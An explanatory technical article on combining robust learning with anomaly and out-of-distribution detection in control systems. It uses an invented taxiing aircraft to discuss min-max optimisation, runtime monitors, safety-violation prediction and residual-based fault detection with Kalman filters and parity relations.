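# Anomaly detection as a complement to robust learning in control and fault detection

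## What a robust learner covers and what it leaves to a detector

Anomaly detection means spotting observations that differ from what engineers have recorded or modelled as normal. Control engineers have used it for decades to find machine faults, such as a stuck valve, a drifting sensor or a motor that has lost half its torque. Out-of-distribution detection, a close relative in machine learning, looks for inputs unlike the data that a model learned from. A robust learner is a model or controller that performs acceptably over a whole stated set of conditions, including the worst in the set. Either method can be used to detect conditions outside that set, so that a simpler controller, a human or an emergency stop can take over.

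### The control loop, disturbances and faults

A control loop has four parts. The plant is the physical system under control, such as a vehicle or a chemical reactor. Sensors measure the plant, a controller turns the measurements into a command, and actuators (motors, valves, rudders) carry out the command. The sensors then measure the plant again, so a bad measurement affects the next one by producing a bad command that puts the plant in the wrong state.

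The running example, which is invented, is a small aircraft taxiing at 10 m/s. A learned controller steers it along the centreline using images from a camera pointed down the runway. The controller issues 20 commands a second, so the aircraft rolls half a metre between commands. Its builders trained it on clear days with side winds up to 8 m/s. Its operational design domain, the written description of where the system should work, covers the same conditions.

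The side wind is a disturbance, which the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) glossary *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* defines as "an unknown (and uncontrolled) input acting on a system". The glossary defines a fault as an "unpermitted deviation of at least one characteristic property or parameter" from the usual condition. Wind pushes on an aircraft that is working properly, whereas a steering actuator that delivers half the commanded force is a change in the aircraft itself.

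That sounds like a clean distinction, but it gets blurry in the equations. Here is a deliberately crude model of the taxiing aircraft:

$$y_{k+1} = y_k + b\,(1-\varphi)\,u_k + w_k$$

where $y_k$ is the distance from the centreline at step $k$, $u_k$ the steering command, $b$ the effect of a healthy actuator, $w_k$ the push of the wind, and $\varphi$ the share of its strength that the actuator has lost. Rearranging gives

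$$y_{k+1} = y_k + b\,u_k + (w_k - \varphi\, b\, u_k).$$

At any single step, the weak actuator has the same effect as an extra gust of size $-\varphi b u_k$. Telling the two apart requires a run of steps, because only the actuator loss grows and shrinks with the steering command.

*Diagnosis and Fault-Tolerant Control*, a textbook by Blanke, Kinnaert and colleagues, instead separates faults from disturbances and modelling errors by how a controller can deal with them. Disturbances and modelling errors are always present, and a fixed controller can reduce their effects through feedback, filtering or robust design. Faults may or may not be present, and the control law has to change when they are, because a fixed controller cannot suppress their effects. The exception is small faults, which a robust controller may tolerate without changing. The book calls this passive fault tolerance. In active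 fault tolerance, a supervisory system diagnoses the fault and then adjusts the controller.

Blanke and colleagues also note a drawback of the passive kind, which is that a controller that compensates for a fault hides it and makes diagnosis harder. On the runway, feedback would make up for a slowly weakening actuator by steering harder. The aircraft would stay near the centreline, and anyone who checked only its position would see nothing wrong until the actuator had little strength left. Adding more robustness or more detection can therefore make the other less effective.

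### Training distribution and shift

For a learned component, "normal" is defined statistically, by the training distribution $P_{\text{train}}(x,y)$. This is the process that produced the training data, where $x$ is the input (here an image) and $y$ is the quantity to predict (say, the distance from the centreline). An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that this process would never, or almost never, produce.

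"Hardly ever" is a loose criterion. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) observes that the field has no generally agreed definition of what makes data OOD. It separates distribution shift from a model's competence on a particular input, two ideas that people often confuse. A distribution shift is a difference between $P_{\text{train}}$ and the distribution that the system meets in use, so it is a property of the whole stream of data. If the aircraft moves to an airfield where 7 m/s winds blow every day instead of once a month, the distribution has shifted although no single image or gust is new. A model can also fail on a rare input without any shift, because its finite training set held too few examples like it.

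In covariate shift, the mildest common kind of distribution shift, the input distribution $p(x)$ changes but the relation between input and answer, $p(y \mid x)$, does not. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines "individual selection bias" the same way. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. They contrast this with concept shift, where a drone's actuators slowly degrade and its learned motion model becomes wrong because the same command in the same state now has a different result. Covariate shift is a convenient assumption because old examples still have correct answers, so an engineer can reweight them to resemble the new conditions. But nobody can check the assumption from unlabelled inputs alone. A stream of snowy images shows that $p(x)$ has changed, but not whether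 $p(y \mid x)$ has changed too.

### The min-max formula

Ordinary training picks the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on the training distribution. Robust learning replaces that one distribution with a set $\mathcal{Q}$ and prepares for the worst member:

$$\theta^{*} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

For each candidate $\theta$, the formula finds the largest expected loss $\ell$ under any distribution $Q$ in the set $\mathcal{Q}$. It then selects the $\theta$ for which this largest value is smallest. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, this is ordinary training. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call $\mathcal{Q}$ the ambiguity set and trace the approach to statistics, operations research and control theory. *Kernel Distributionally Robust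 Optimization* (2020) compares this approach with an older form that guards against the worst single value of an uncertain quantity instead of the worst distribution.

Suppose the aircraft's builders have two candidate controllers, with these average distances from the centreline (the numbers are made up):

| | Calm days | 8 m/s side wind |
|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 0.2 m | 1.5 m |
| Controller B | 0.5 m | 0.8 m |

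If 95% of the training days are calm, A averages 0.27 m and B 0.52 m, so ordinary training picks A. The min-max rule compares their worst cases, 1.5 m for A and 0.8 m for B, and picks B, even though B performs worse than A on calm days, which make up most of the year.

Several well-known methods roughly follow this pattern. In adversarial training, an adversary searches for the most damaging change to each training example within fixed limits, such as a small bound on how much any pixel may change, and the model trains on the result. Adversaries can also act on a machine's motion. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) describes one earlier method in which the adversary acts on chosen joints of a robot, and another in which it adds its own action to the robot's.

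H-infinity control is the control engineer's version of robust learning. The designer chooses the controller that minimises the largest possible ratio between the energy of the resulting error and the energy of the disturbance. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) cites a book on the method whose title includes "minimax design problems" and "a dynamic game approach"; the two players are the controller and the disturbance. Unusually, the set of disturbances it covers includes those of any finite size, and the bound on the error grows with the disturbance, so doubling the wind doubles the bound. The guarantee is limited by the model of the plant. If the rudder reaches its stop or the actuator fails, the linear equations behind the bound no longer describe the aircraft.

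Domain randomisation is a looser fit. Engineers train the controller in a simulator while varying conditions such as friction, mass and lighting, hoping that real conditions fall within the range they covered. *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* (2021) describes it as the most widely used way for roboticists to get from simulation to hardware. But *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that it typically optimises the average over the variations, not the worst case. In the table above, if calm and windy days are sampled equally, A averages 0.85 m and B 0.65 m, so B is better. If 95% of the days are calm, A is better again, because a dangerous condition with a small weight has little effect on the average.

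### Where the promise ends

Call the value that the min-max rule achieves $V$. Then the expected loss is at most $V$ for every distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$. For a distribution outside $\mathcal{Q}$ the formula gives no bound whatever, good or bad. (Even inside, $V$ limits an average, so single bad runs can exceed it.)

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) reports a simulation very similar to the invented aircraft example. A neural network trained on images of clear mornings estimated an aircraft's position on the runway, and a controller steered by the estimate. Each run began in clear weather, and rain started after 20 seconds. The position estimates went bad at once, and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs. The controller had coped with small errors until then, so the result shows how abruptly a system can fail when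 conditions differ from its training data. It doesn't show how well a network trained on rain would have done.

A controller does not always fail outside its training conditions. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) studied TaxiNet, which steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images, under 12 combinations of runway, cloud and time of day, and computed the starting positions from which the aircraft would run off the runway. These positions changed with the conditions, sometimes unexpectedly. A view that led to failure by day could be harmless at night, because the runway lights helped the network estimate the aircraft's position.

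Adding conditions to $\mathcal{Q}$ can only raise $V$ or leave it unchanged, because the worst case over a larger set is at least as bad as the worst case over any smaller set inside it. A controller that must tolerate everything will be overly cautious in ordinary conditions, if an acceptable controller exists at all. Sinha and colleagues add that it is often unclear how large the set should be when conditions shift. Designers also can't include conditions they haven't thought of.

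Four troubles for the taxiing aircraft lie beyond its set, and they differ in kind:

- A side wind stronger than 8 m/s. This is a disturbance of a familiar type in an unfamiliar amount, and the images look perfectly normal.
- A weakened steering actuator. The images again look normal, at least until the aircraft drifts, but the link between command and motion has changed.
- A smeared lens. The plant responds as it always did. The pictures are wrong.
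- Snow on the runway. No component has failed, yet the images are unlike anything in the training data, and the tyres probably grip less as well.

A detector that inspects only images has a decent chance of catching the problems with the lens and the snow, but may catch those with the wind and the actuator only late. Researchers disagree about what a detector should flag. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish monitors of the operating conditions, of unfamiliar inputs and of odd behaviour in the model itself.

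### Performing well, and knowing when not

A 2016 research agenda on accidents in machine learning describes both jobs. A model trains on a distribution $p_0$ and then runs on a possibly different one, $p^*$, with few or no labelled examples from it. To do reasonably on $p^*$, the model should often perform well there and should also be one that "knows when it is performing badly", ideally so that it can act cautiously or bring in a human. In practice, this means that some number available while the system runs has to rise when the errors do. The model's own confidence is a poor candidate. The agenda's example is a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which does badly on noisy ones but often remains highly confident.

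The min-max formula is meant to ensure good performance within $\mathcal{Q}$, and a detector is meant to give a warning. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction between robustness, which means withstanding hazards, and monitoring, which means identifying them. Classifiers can use a compact version of this idea called the reject option, which lets them decline to answer for a stated penalty.

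The 2016 agenda noted that methods existed for falling back on a conservative policy under uncertainty, but its writers knew of no work that had combined them with the detection of out-of-distribution (OOD) failures. This gap was more in machine learning than in engineering at large. Active fault tolerance means diagnosing a fault and then changing the controller, and Marcel Staroswiecki, who co-wrote *Diagnosis and Fault-Tolerant Control*, has worked with his group on fault detection, isolation and recovery since 1986. The combination now exists for learned perception too. In the taxiing work, Sinha and colleagues fix a bound on the perception error, use a robust controller that tolerates any error within it, and calibrate a detector to trigger a fallback when the error exceeds it. They also cite earlier systems that switched controllers on an OOD alarm, usually assuming that the fallback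 would be safe whenever it was needed.

Control engineering and machine learning developed their detection methods mostly separately. In control, *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) already covered methods ranging from filters sensitive to specific failures to statistical tests on the gap between predicted and measured signals. The machine-learning work took shape in the 1990s under the name of novelty detection. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* identified inputs unlike the training data as an important potential source of error in industrial neural networks. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, learned a model of "normal" states and used departures from it to find epileptic seizures in medical recordings. Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic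 Systems*, made an early connection between the fields by applying novelty detection to fault monitoring, where the training data never cover every fault. Deep learning later produced its own literature, including Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2017 baseline for detecting misclassified and out-of-distribution examples, which *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022) cites in its work on drones. The two fields have since begun to share vocabulary. IFAC (2026) lists anomaly detection, deep learning and safe learning among the keywords for its 2027 symposium on fault detection.

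### Four measures of a detector

A detector turns observations into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of anomalous samples it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal samples it flags or, in some work, the number of false alarms per hour. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal sample, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault or shift to the alarm.

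Even a small false alarm rate can make a detector unusable on a runway. The taxiing controller handles 72,000 images an hour, so a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of them produces 72 false alarms an hour. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for high detection rates together with few false alarms because operators who hear too many alarms stop responding to them. Delay also matters, since the aircraft travels 10 m along the runway each second. AUROC doesn't measure delay, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can still raise its first alarm after the aircraft has left the runway.

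## Deciding what the detector must flag

Before engineers can build a score, they have to decide which situations deserve an alarm. The literature offers four candidates:

- Domain exits, where the system is operating outside its written operational design domain.
- Unfamiliar (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the training data.
- Model errors, where the learned model gives a wrong answer.
- Safety violations, where the whole system is about to break a safety requirement, such as staying on the runway.

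The four are easy to confuse. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) reviewed the field in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* and found that some researchers use a detector's accuracy to judge how safely a system will operate, as if "unfamiliar" meant "unsafe".

### The world, the design domain and the model

A diagram of regions by Hodge and colleagues helps to separate the detector's targets. The largest region, $W$, holds all the data the system could encounter. It contains $C$, the operational design domain, where engineers must show that the system is safe. $M$, the region the model has learned, only approximates $C$. Some of $C$ therefore lies outside $M$, typically because the training data there were too sparse. $M$ also contains gaps, labelled $B$, where the model fails because of its structure or training.

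Their example is a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside $C$. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside $C$ but may be outside $M$. A third sign is in $B$ because the training settings with the best overall score left the model unable to recognise it.

A check for domain exits would flag the Chinese sign and pass the other two. A check for unfamiliar inputs has a fair chance of catching the rare sign as well. The sign in $B$ may be common in the training data, so only a check for model errors would reliably catch it. (Hodge and colleagues call inputs in $B$ out-of-distribution relative to the model, which is a broader use of the term than most.)

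The diagram doesn't show which errors are dangerous. A misread parking sign and a misread stop sign could both be in $B$, but only the misread stop sign is likely to cause a crash.

### Flagging the model's errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor's real job is to reject wrong answers, and that researchers adopted unfamiliarity as a stand-in. They define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs on which it is right:

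$$D_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible inputs and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer for $x$. The ideal monitor accepts every input in $D_f$ and rejects every other input:

$$m_f^*(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \in D_f \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They call this task out-of-model-scope detection. The ideal monitor is specific to one model, so retraining the model changes which inputs the monitor should reject. In OOD detection, by contrast, the right answers depend only on the task and the training data.

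Nobody can run the ideal monitor, because $\Omega(x)$ isn't available during operation. If it were, the model would be unnecessary. In practice, engineers build both kinds of detector by fitting a description of "normal" to the training data and rejecting whatever falls outside it. The detectors differ in whether engineers score them on rejecting unfamiliar inputs or on rejecting wrong answers.

The second test is more clearly defined. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images in steps and measured a classifier's accuracy at each step. Accuracy was 93.7% at a brightness factor of 1, 80.4% at 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. There is no obvious factor at which the images become out-of-distribution, but anyone with the labels can count the classifier's errors at each step.

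Their main experiment measured how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They took three standard image datasets and paired each with nine sets of OOD images: three with objects of new classes, three with altered images (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three with adversarial attacks. Testing each pair with two network architectures gave 54 scenarios. They then simulated a detector that rejected every OOD image and accepted every normal one.

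On the new classes, the perfect detector's median detection rate for model errors was below 0.93. The errors it missed were ordinary test images that the classifier had mislabelled. Results were worse for altered images and adversarial attacks, where the detector also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

The 7% figure depends heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a classifier with 93.7% accuracy sees 10,000 normal images, on which it makes 630 errors, and 10,000 images of new classes, all of which it must get wrong. A perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. With only 1,000 images of new classes, it catches 61% of the errors. Unfamiliar inputs are probably much rarer in most real operation than in a test set built to contain them, so errors on familiar inputs would make up more of the total.

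Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios, and the two tests ranked them differently. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the network's internal features for the training images, had the highest detection rate for errors but not for OOD images. Excluding misclassified training images from a simple version raised its average detection rate for errors from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss in precision (the share of its rejections that were justified).

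All of these experiments concern image classifiers, whose predictions are either right or wrong. The taxiing aircraft's estimate of its distance from the centreline always has some error, so its designers would also have to choose how large an error the detector must flag.

### Looking for the features that the model relies on

Another way to approach model errors is to look inside the network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) studied a network that locates the four corners of a runway in images taken on approach. European aviation guidance calls for monitoring a model's internal representation as well as its inputs and outputs, and they aimed to provide that internal monitoring.

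The network splits an image into 256 patches and computes 384 numbers for each. Valentin and colleagues approximated each patch's numbers as a combination of at most eight patterns, called atoms, from a dictionary of 512. They then sorted the atoms into content and style using images from four sources, a mixture of simulators and satellite pictures, which show similar scenes in different visual styles. An atom that appears about equally often in all four sources counts as content, because it probably responds to something like a runway edge. An atom concentrated in one or two sources counts as style. They split the atoms at the median, so half are content by construction.

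The part of the network that outputs the corner positions placed about 82% of its weight on content atoms. A second network, trained from scratch, had almost the same share (80%) but a median error of 3.2 pixels, against 1.9 for the first, so the share can't be a good measure of accuracy.

Their monitor checks which atoms are active and rejects the image if too few of the useful ones are. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 using 34 of the 512 atoms, but the images it had to reject were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame. The test shows that the monitor can detect whether a runway is in view, which is much easier than detecting whether the estimated corners are misplaced.

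Valentin and colleagues also use the name "out-of-model-scope", but they apply it to images for which the network's representation lacks the features its output relies on. If those features are all present and the predicted corners are still ten pixels off, the image is in scope by their definition but out of scope by that of Guérin and colleagues. Valentin and colleagues also acknowledge that if all four image sources share a quirk such as clear skies, atoms that respond to it will count as content. The taxiing aircraft would have this problem, since its builders trained it only on clear days.

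### Flagging danger to the whole system

A model can be wrong without causing harm. In their 2022 paper on robotics, Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should judge the competence of the whole robot instead of one model inside it. They imagine a delivery drone whose vision network misses unfamiliar types of objects. Missing a strange bird far away is less likely to cause a collision than missing a nearby tree. Speed also matters, because a fast drone that misses an obstacle in a single image may be unable to avoid it.

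How much an error matters therefore depends on what the robot is doing. Sinha and colleagues consider the model's uncertainty on an input a useful first measurement, but a monitor also has to work out how that uncertainty affects planning and control. Their paper is a research agenda, so it gives no algorithm for this.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, built a monitor that predicts safety violations directly. They first showed why unfamiliarity is a poor substitute for this prediction, using the standard control problem of balancing a pole on a cart that moves left and right. They trained a small neural network to control the cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass, and ran 100 simulations for each setting. They counted the system as safe while the pole stayed within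 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre.

In many of the new settings, the cart and pole moved in ways that were very unlikely under the training distribution but stayed well within the limits, so an OOD detector would have raised an unnecessary alarm. Some changes did impair control, including stronger gravity and a certain range of pole lengths.

For a car that must stay more than $c$ metres from every obstacle, Lin and colleagues define a safety margin over the next $H$ steps:

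$$\rho_t = \min_{t \le t' \le t+H}\ \min_i\ d(p_{t'}, o_i) - c$$

where $d$ is distance, $p_{t'}$ is the car's position at step $t'$ and $o_i$ is the position of obstacle $i$. A positive $\rho_t$ means that the car stays clear. The monitor works in four steps:

1. A neural network takes the car's last five states and predicts the next five.
2. The monitor computes the safety margin for the predicted path.
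3. It raises an alarm if this margin is smaller than an allowance $C_t$ for prediction error.
4. Five steps later, it compares the predicted margin with the true one and adjusts $C_t$.

The adjustment, called adaptive conformal prediction, enlarges the allowance after the predictor has been too optimistic and slowly shrinks it otherwise. It aims to keep the allowance large enough 90% of the time. The guarantee holds for any shift in the data, but only as an average over many steps. With the settings that Lin and colleagues chose, the allowance is guaranteed to be large enough in at least a fraction $0.9 - 21/T$ of $T$ steps. Over 200 steps that is 79.5%, and the misses could all happen at the worst moments.

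A large allowance also causes false alarms. To limit these, the monitor saves the paths it predicted badly, and Lin and colleagues train extra predictors on them.

They tested the monitor in two simulations. In one, a small car drove around a hallway 1.5 m wide, steering by 21 laser distance readings. They removed some of these readings or added noise. In the other, they trained a race car's controller with one other car on the track and tested it with up to five. The table shows the detection rate (the share of violations the monitor predicted) followed by the precision (the share of alarms that were correct), averaged over ten trials.

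| Monitor | Five readings missing | Noisy readings | Up to five other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.71 |
| With allowance | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.97 / 0.54 |
| With allowance and extra predictors | 0.94 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

The full monitor detected nearly all violations, and its alarms came an average of more than 4.7 steps ahead, out of a possible five. But with several other cars on the track, about four in ten alarms were false.

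The bottom row also describes a monitor that has already learned from the new conditions. The middle row is a better guide to performance when a shift first appears. With five readings missing, the monitor in that row failed to predict 44% of the violations.

A more serious limitation is that Lin and colleagues assume error-free knowledge of the car's state, the map and the obstacles. The monitor received the car's true position even while the controller steered by corrupted readings. On the taxiing aircraft, a smeared lens would corrupt the position estimate, so this monitor would need another source of position.

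Hodge and colleagues agree that an OOD input isn't necessarily unsafe. But they point out that a safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, assumes a particular design domain. Outside that domain, nobody has shown that the system is safe, even if it is still working. That is a good reason to flag when the system leaves the domain, whatever else the detector does.

### The four targets on the runway

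The table lists the taxiing aircraft's four problems and one harmless case, a newly painted symbol beside the centreline that appears in none of the training images and doesn't affect the position estimate. In this example, the aircraft must stay within 5 m of the centreline, a position error above 0.5 m counts as a model error, and the detector for unfamiliar inputs receives only camera images.

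| Situation | Domain exit | Unfamiliar input | Model error | Safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side wind above 8 m/s | Yes | Not until the aircraft drifts | Not at first | If the wind overpowers the steering |
| Weakened actuator | No, unless the domain covers the aircraft's condition | Not until the aircraft drifts | Not at first | If too little steering force remains |
| Smeared lens | No, for the same reason | Yes | Probably | If the errors are large and persistent |
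| Snow | Yes | Yes | Probably | If the estimates or the grip become bad enough |
| New painted symbol | No | Yes | No | No |

The weakened actuator is the hardest case, because checks for the first three targets may all miss it initially. A detector that compared steering commands with the aircraft's motion could flag the change much sooner.

Only a detector that monitors the target in the last column can catch all four problems and ignore the painted symbol, but its alarms may come late. At 20 commands a second, a five-step prediction extends a quarter of a second ahead, during which the aircraft rolls 2.5 m. A mechanic would want much earlier warning of a failing actuator. Designers therefore have reason to monitor more than one target.

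### What the designer must know in advance

To detect domain exits, designers need written limits and a way to measure each condition. They can check a wind limit of 8 m/s with just a wind gauge, but "clear day" is harder to measure. The detector will miss a fault that nobody thought to include in the domain.

To detect unfamiliar inputs, designers need a good record of normal operation and must decide which differences matter. They don't need examples of failure, or even correct answers for the recorded inputs. However, the detector also raises alarms about harmless novelties such as the painted symbol.

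If the detector must flag model errors, designers need a finished model, a tolerance and many inputs with known correct answers, and they have to repeat the work whenever they retrain the model. The inputs should cover different kinds of trouble, because a monitor that catches one kind may miss another. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) list errors on familiar data, objects of new classes, bad weather and sensor faults, known objects with unusual features (such as an overturned truck), and deliberate attacks. The approach of Valentin and colleagues also requires someone to specify which internal features the model ought to use, which they leave to future work.

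Predicting safety violations requires a precise safety rule, a model of how the system will move and trustworthy measurements of its state. Ferreira and colleagues describe how engineers derive such a rule for a factory robot that must not hit anyone, by comparing its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser can measure. The rule is harder to define for a self-driving car, which should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser alone can't tell the two apart, and stopping for everything would make the car far less useful. The car needs a learned vision model to distinguish them, so the safety monitor would depend on the same kind of component it is meant to check.

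## Building a residual from a model of the plant

To detect a weakened steering actuator early, control engineers need to know how far a healthy aircraft would have turned for each command. They calculate this with a model of the plant. The residual is the difference between the calculated turn and the turn measured by the sensors.

*Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems* (Lou, Willsky and Verghese, 1983) states that every method of failure detection relies on redundancy, meaning known relations among the measured variables. Redundancy can come from extra hardware, such as a second gyroscope, or from calculations with a model of the plant.

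### From a model to an alarm

The usual starting point is a linear state-space model with separate terms for disturbances and faults:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + E d_t + F f_t + w_t$$
$$y_t = C x_t + G f_t + v_t$$

The state $x$ holds the quantities that determine how the plant will move next, such as yaw rate (how fast the nose swings left or right) and sideways speed. The commands are $u$ and the sensor readings are $y$. The unknown terms are the disturbance $d$, the fault $f$, the plant noise $w$, and the sensor noise $v$. The matrices describe how each term acts. For example, an actuator fault enters through $F$ and a sensor fault through $G$.

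Designers distinguish disturbances from noise partly for convenience. *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2026) describes a disturbance as having few components but a large effect, so designers try to cancel it completely. Noise may have many components, each with a limited effect, and designers only try to keep its effect small.

An actuator that has lost a fraction $\varphi$ of its strength fits this model with $f_t = -\varphi u_t$ and $F = B$. Willsky (1984), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, notes that a change in a sensor's gain similarly looks like a bias that varies with the signal. In his experience, a detector designed for a bias can often detect the change in gain too, although its estimate of the bias is then meaningless.

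Sensors rarely measure the whole state, so the detector estimates it with an observer. This is a copy of the model that receives the same commands as the plant and corrects itself after every reading. The Kalman filter is an observer that calculates the best size of correction from the noise covariances, $Q$ for $w$ and $R$ for $v$. Each time step goes as follows:

1. Predict the state and the covariance of its error: $\hat{x}_t^- = A\hat{x}_{t-1} + Bu_{t-1}$ and $P_t^- = AP_{t-1}A^\top + Q$.
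2. Subtract the predicted reading from the real one: $r_t = y_t - C\hat{x}_t^-$. For a Kalman filter, this residual is also called the innovation.
3. Work out how much the residual should vary: $S_t = CP_t^-C^\top + R$.
4. Normalise: $J_t = r_t^\top S_t^{-1} r_t$.
5. Raise an alarm if $J_t$ exceeds the threshold.
6. Correct the estimate for the next step: $K_t = P_t^-C^\top S_t^{-1}$, $\hat{x}_t = \hat{x}_t^- + K_t r_t$ and $P_t = P_t^- - K_t C P_t^-$.

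If the plant is healthy, the model is right and the noise is Gaussian, the residuals average zero and are uncorrelated over time. $J_t$ then follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per sensor. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 6.63 with one sensor, 9.21 with two and 11.34 with three. Willsky credits a 1971 paper by Mehra and Peschon with proposing this test for filter innovations, along with a test of whether the residuals are uncorrelated.

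Because the model is linear, a fault adds a contribution to the residual that the healthy plant would have produced. Whether the alarm sounds therefore depends on the size of that contribution relative to $S_t$. *A Robust Fault Detection Filter for Linear Time-Varying System with Non-Gaussian Noise* (2025) splits the residual into the same two parts for a filter that doesn't assume Gaussian noise.

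Real noise often violates the assumptions. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables Using Distributed Deformation Sensing* (2026) applies a Kalman filter to undersea cables and tests the average of recent innovations. It recommends setting the threshold from data if the forces on the cable are non-Gaussian or correlated in time. *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection* (2023) suggests estimating an uncertain covariance from residuals recorded without faults.

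### A weak actuator on the runway

Suppose the taxiing aircraft's yaw rate $\omega$, in degrees per second, follows

$$\omega_{t+1} = 0.8\,\omega_t + 0.2\,u_t$$

when nothing disturbs it. A steady command of 1 produces a steady yaw rate of 1 degree per second. The gyroscope is accurate enough for each prediction to start from its latest reading, and small bumps and gusts give the residual a standard deviation of 0.05.

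Now the actuator drops to half strength while the command is 1. The plant receives a push of 0.1 instead of 0.2, so each residual shifts by 0.1, or two standard deviations. A 1% test raises an alarm when the residual is more than 2.58 standard deviations from zero (the square root of 6.63). The shifted residual crosses that threshold only when noise moves it at least another 0.58 standard deviations in the same direction, which happens about 28% of the time.

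The test therefore misses the fault on 72% of samples, even though the actuator has lost half its strength. It also gives 720 false alarms an hour at 20 samples a second. For this reason, practical detectors accumulate evidence over many samples.

Detection also depends on the command. With a command of 0.2, the same fault shifts the residual by only 0.02, and the alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.6%. When the aircraft needs no steering, the fault does not affect the residual. Sheikhi and colleagues describe active fault diagnosis, in which engineers choose commands that make faults easier to detect. Pilots do something similar when they move the controls before take-off.

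Adding a sensor can make a fault harder to detect. If the detector adds a second, independent reading that the actuator fault doesn't affect, the threshold rises from 6.63 to 9.21 while the fault's contribution stays the same, so the detection rate falls from 28% to 20%. Several small tests are often better than one large test when monitoring for many faults.

### Parity relations

The yaw-rate residual doesn't really need an observer. It comes from one equation containing only commands and readings:

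$$r_{t+1} = \omega_{t+1} - 0.8\,\omega_t - 0.2\,u_t$$

This is a parity relation, an equation whose two sides balance when the plant is healthy. For a larger plant, an engineer stacks the readings from $L$ successive steps into one long vector:

$$Y = O\,x + T\,U$$

where $x$ is the unknown state at the start of the window, $U$ holds the commands, and $O$ and $T$ follow from the model. The engineer then finds a matrix $V$ with $VO = 0$. Multiplying by $V$ removes the unknown state, which leaves a residual that depends only on recorded data:

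$$r = V(Y - TU)$$

A long enough window always contains such a relation, because the number of readings eventually exceeds the number of unknown state variables.

Patton and Chen proved that a parity relation corresponds to a deadbeat observer, one whose error becomes zero after a fixed number of steps. Sheikhi and colleagues recommend designing the residual in parity form for simplicity, then running it as an observer to reduce the computation at each step. They also cite a proof by Ding and colleagues that observer-based and transfer-function-based designs are equivalent.

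The statistics can still differ. If the gyroscope were noisy, the error in each reading would enter two successive yaw-rate residuals, once through $\omega_{t+1}$ and once through $\omega_t$, so the residuals would be correlated. *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection* notes that residuals from methods other than the Kalman filter are usually correlated, which complicates the choice of threshold.

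### Finding which part failed

One residual can reveal that something is wrong, but the response may depend on which part has failed. Give the aircraft a second gyroscope and it has three useful residuals. The first, $r_1$, is the difference between the two gyroscopes. The second, $r_2$, checks gyroscope 2 against the steering model, and $r_3$ checks gyroscope 1 against it. Each leaves out one component, so a fault in that component can't affect it:

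| Fault | $r_1$: gyro 1 against gyro 2 | $r_2$: gyro 2 against model | $r_3$: gyro 1 against model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering actuator | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gyroscope 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gyroscope 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A 1 means the fault should push the residual over its threshold. The three rows differ, so the pattern of alarms identifies the faulty part. Paul Frank, who helped develop observer-based diagnosis, called this arrangement the generalised observer scheme.

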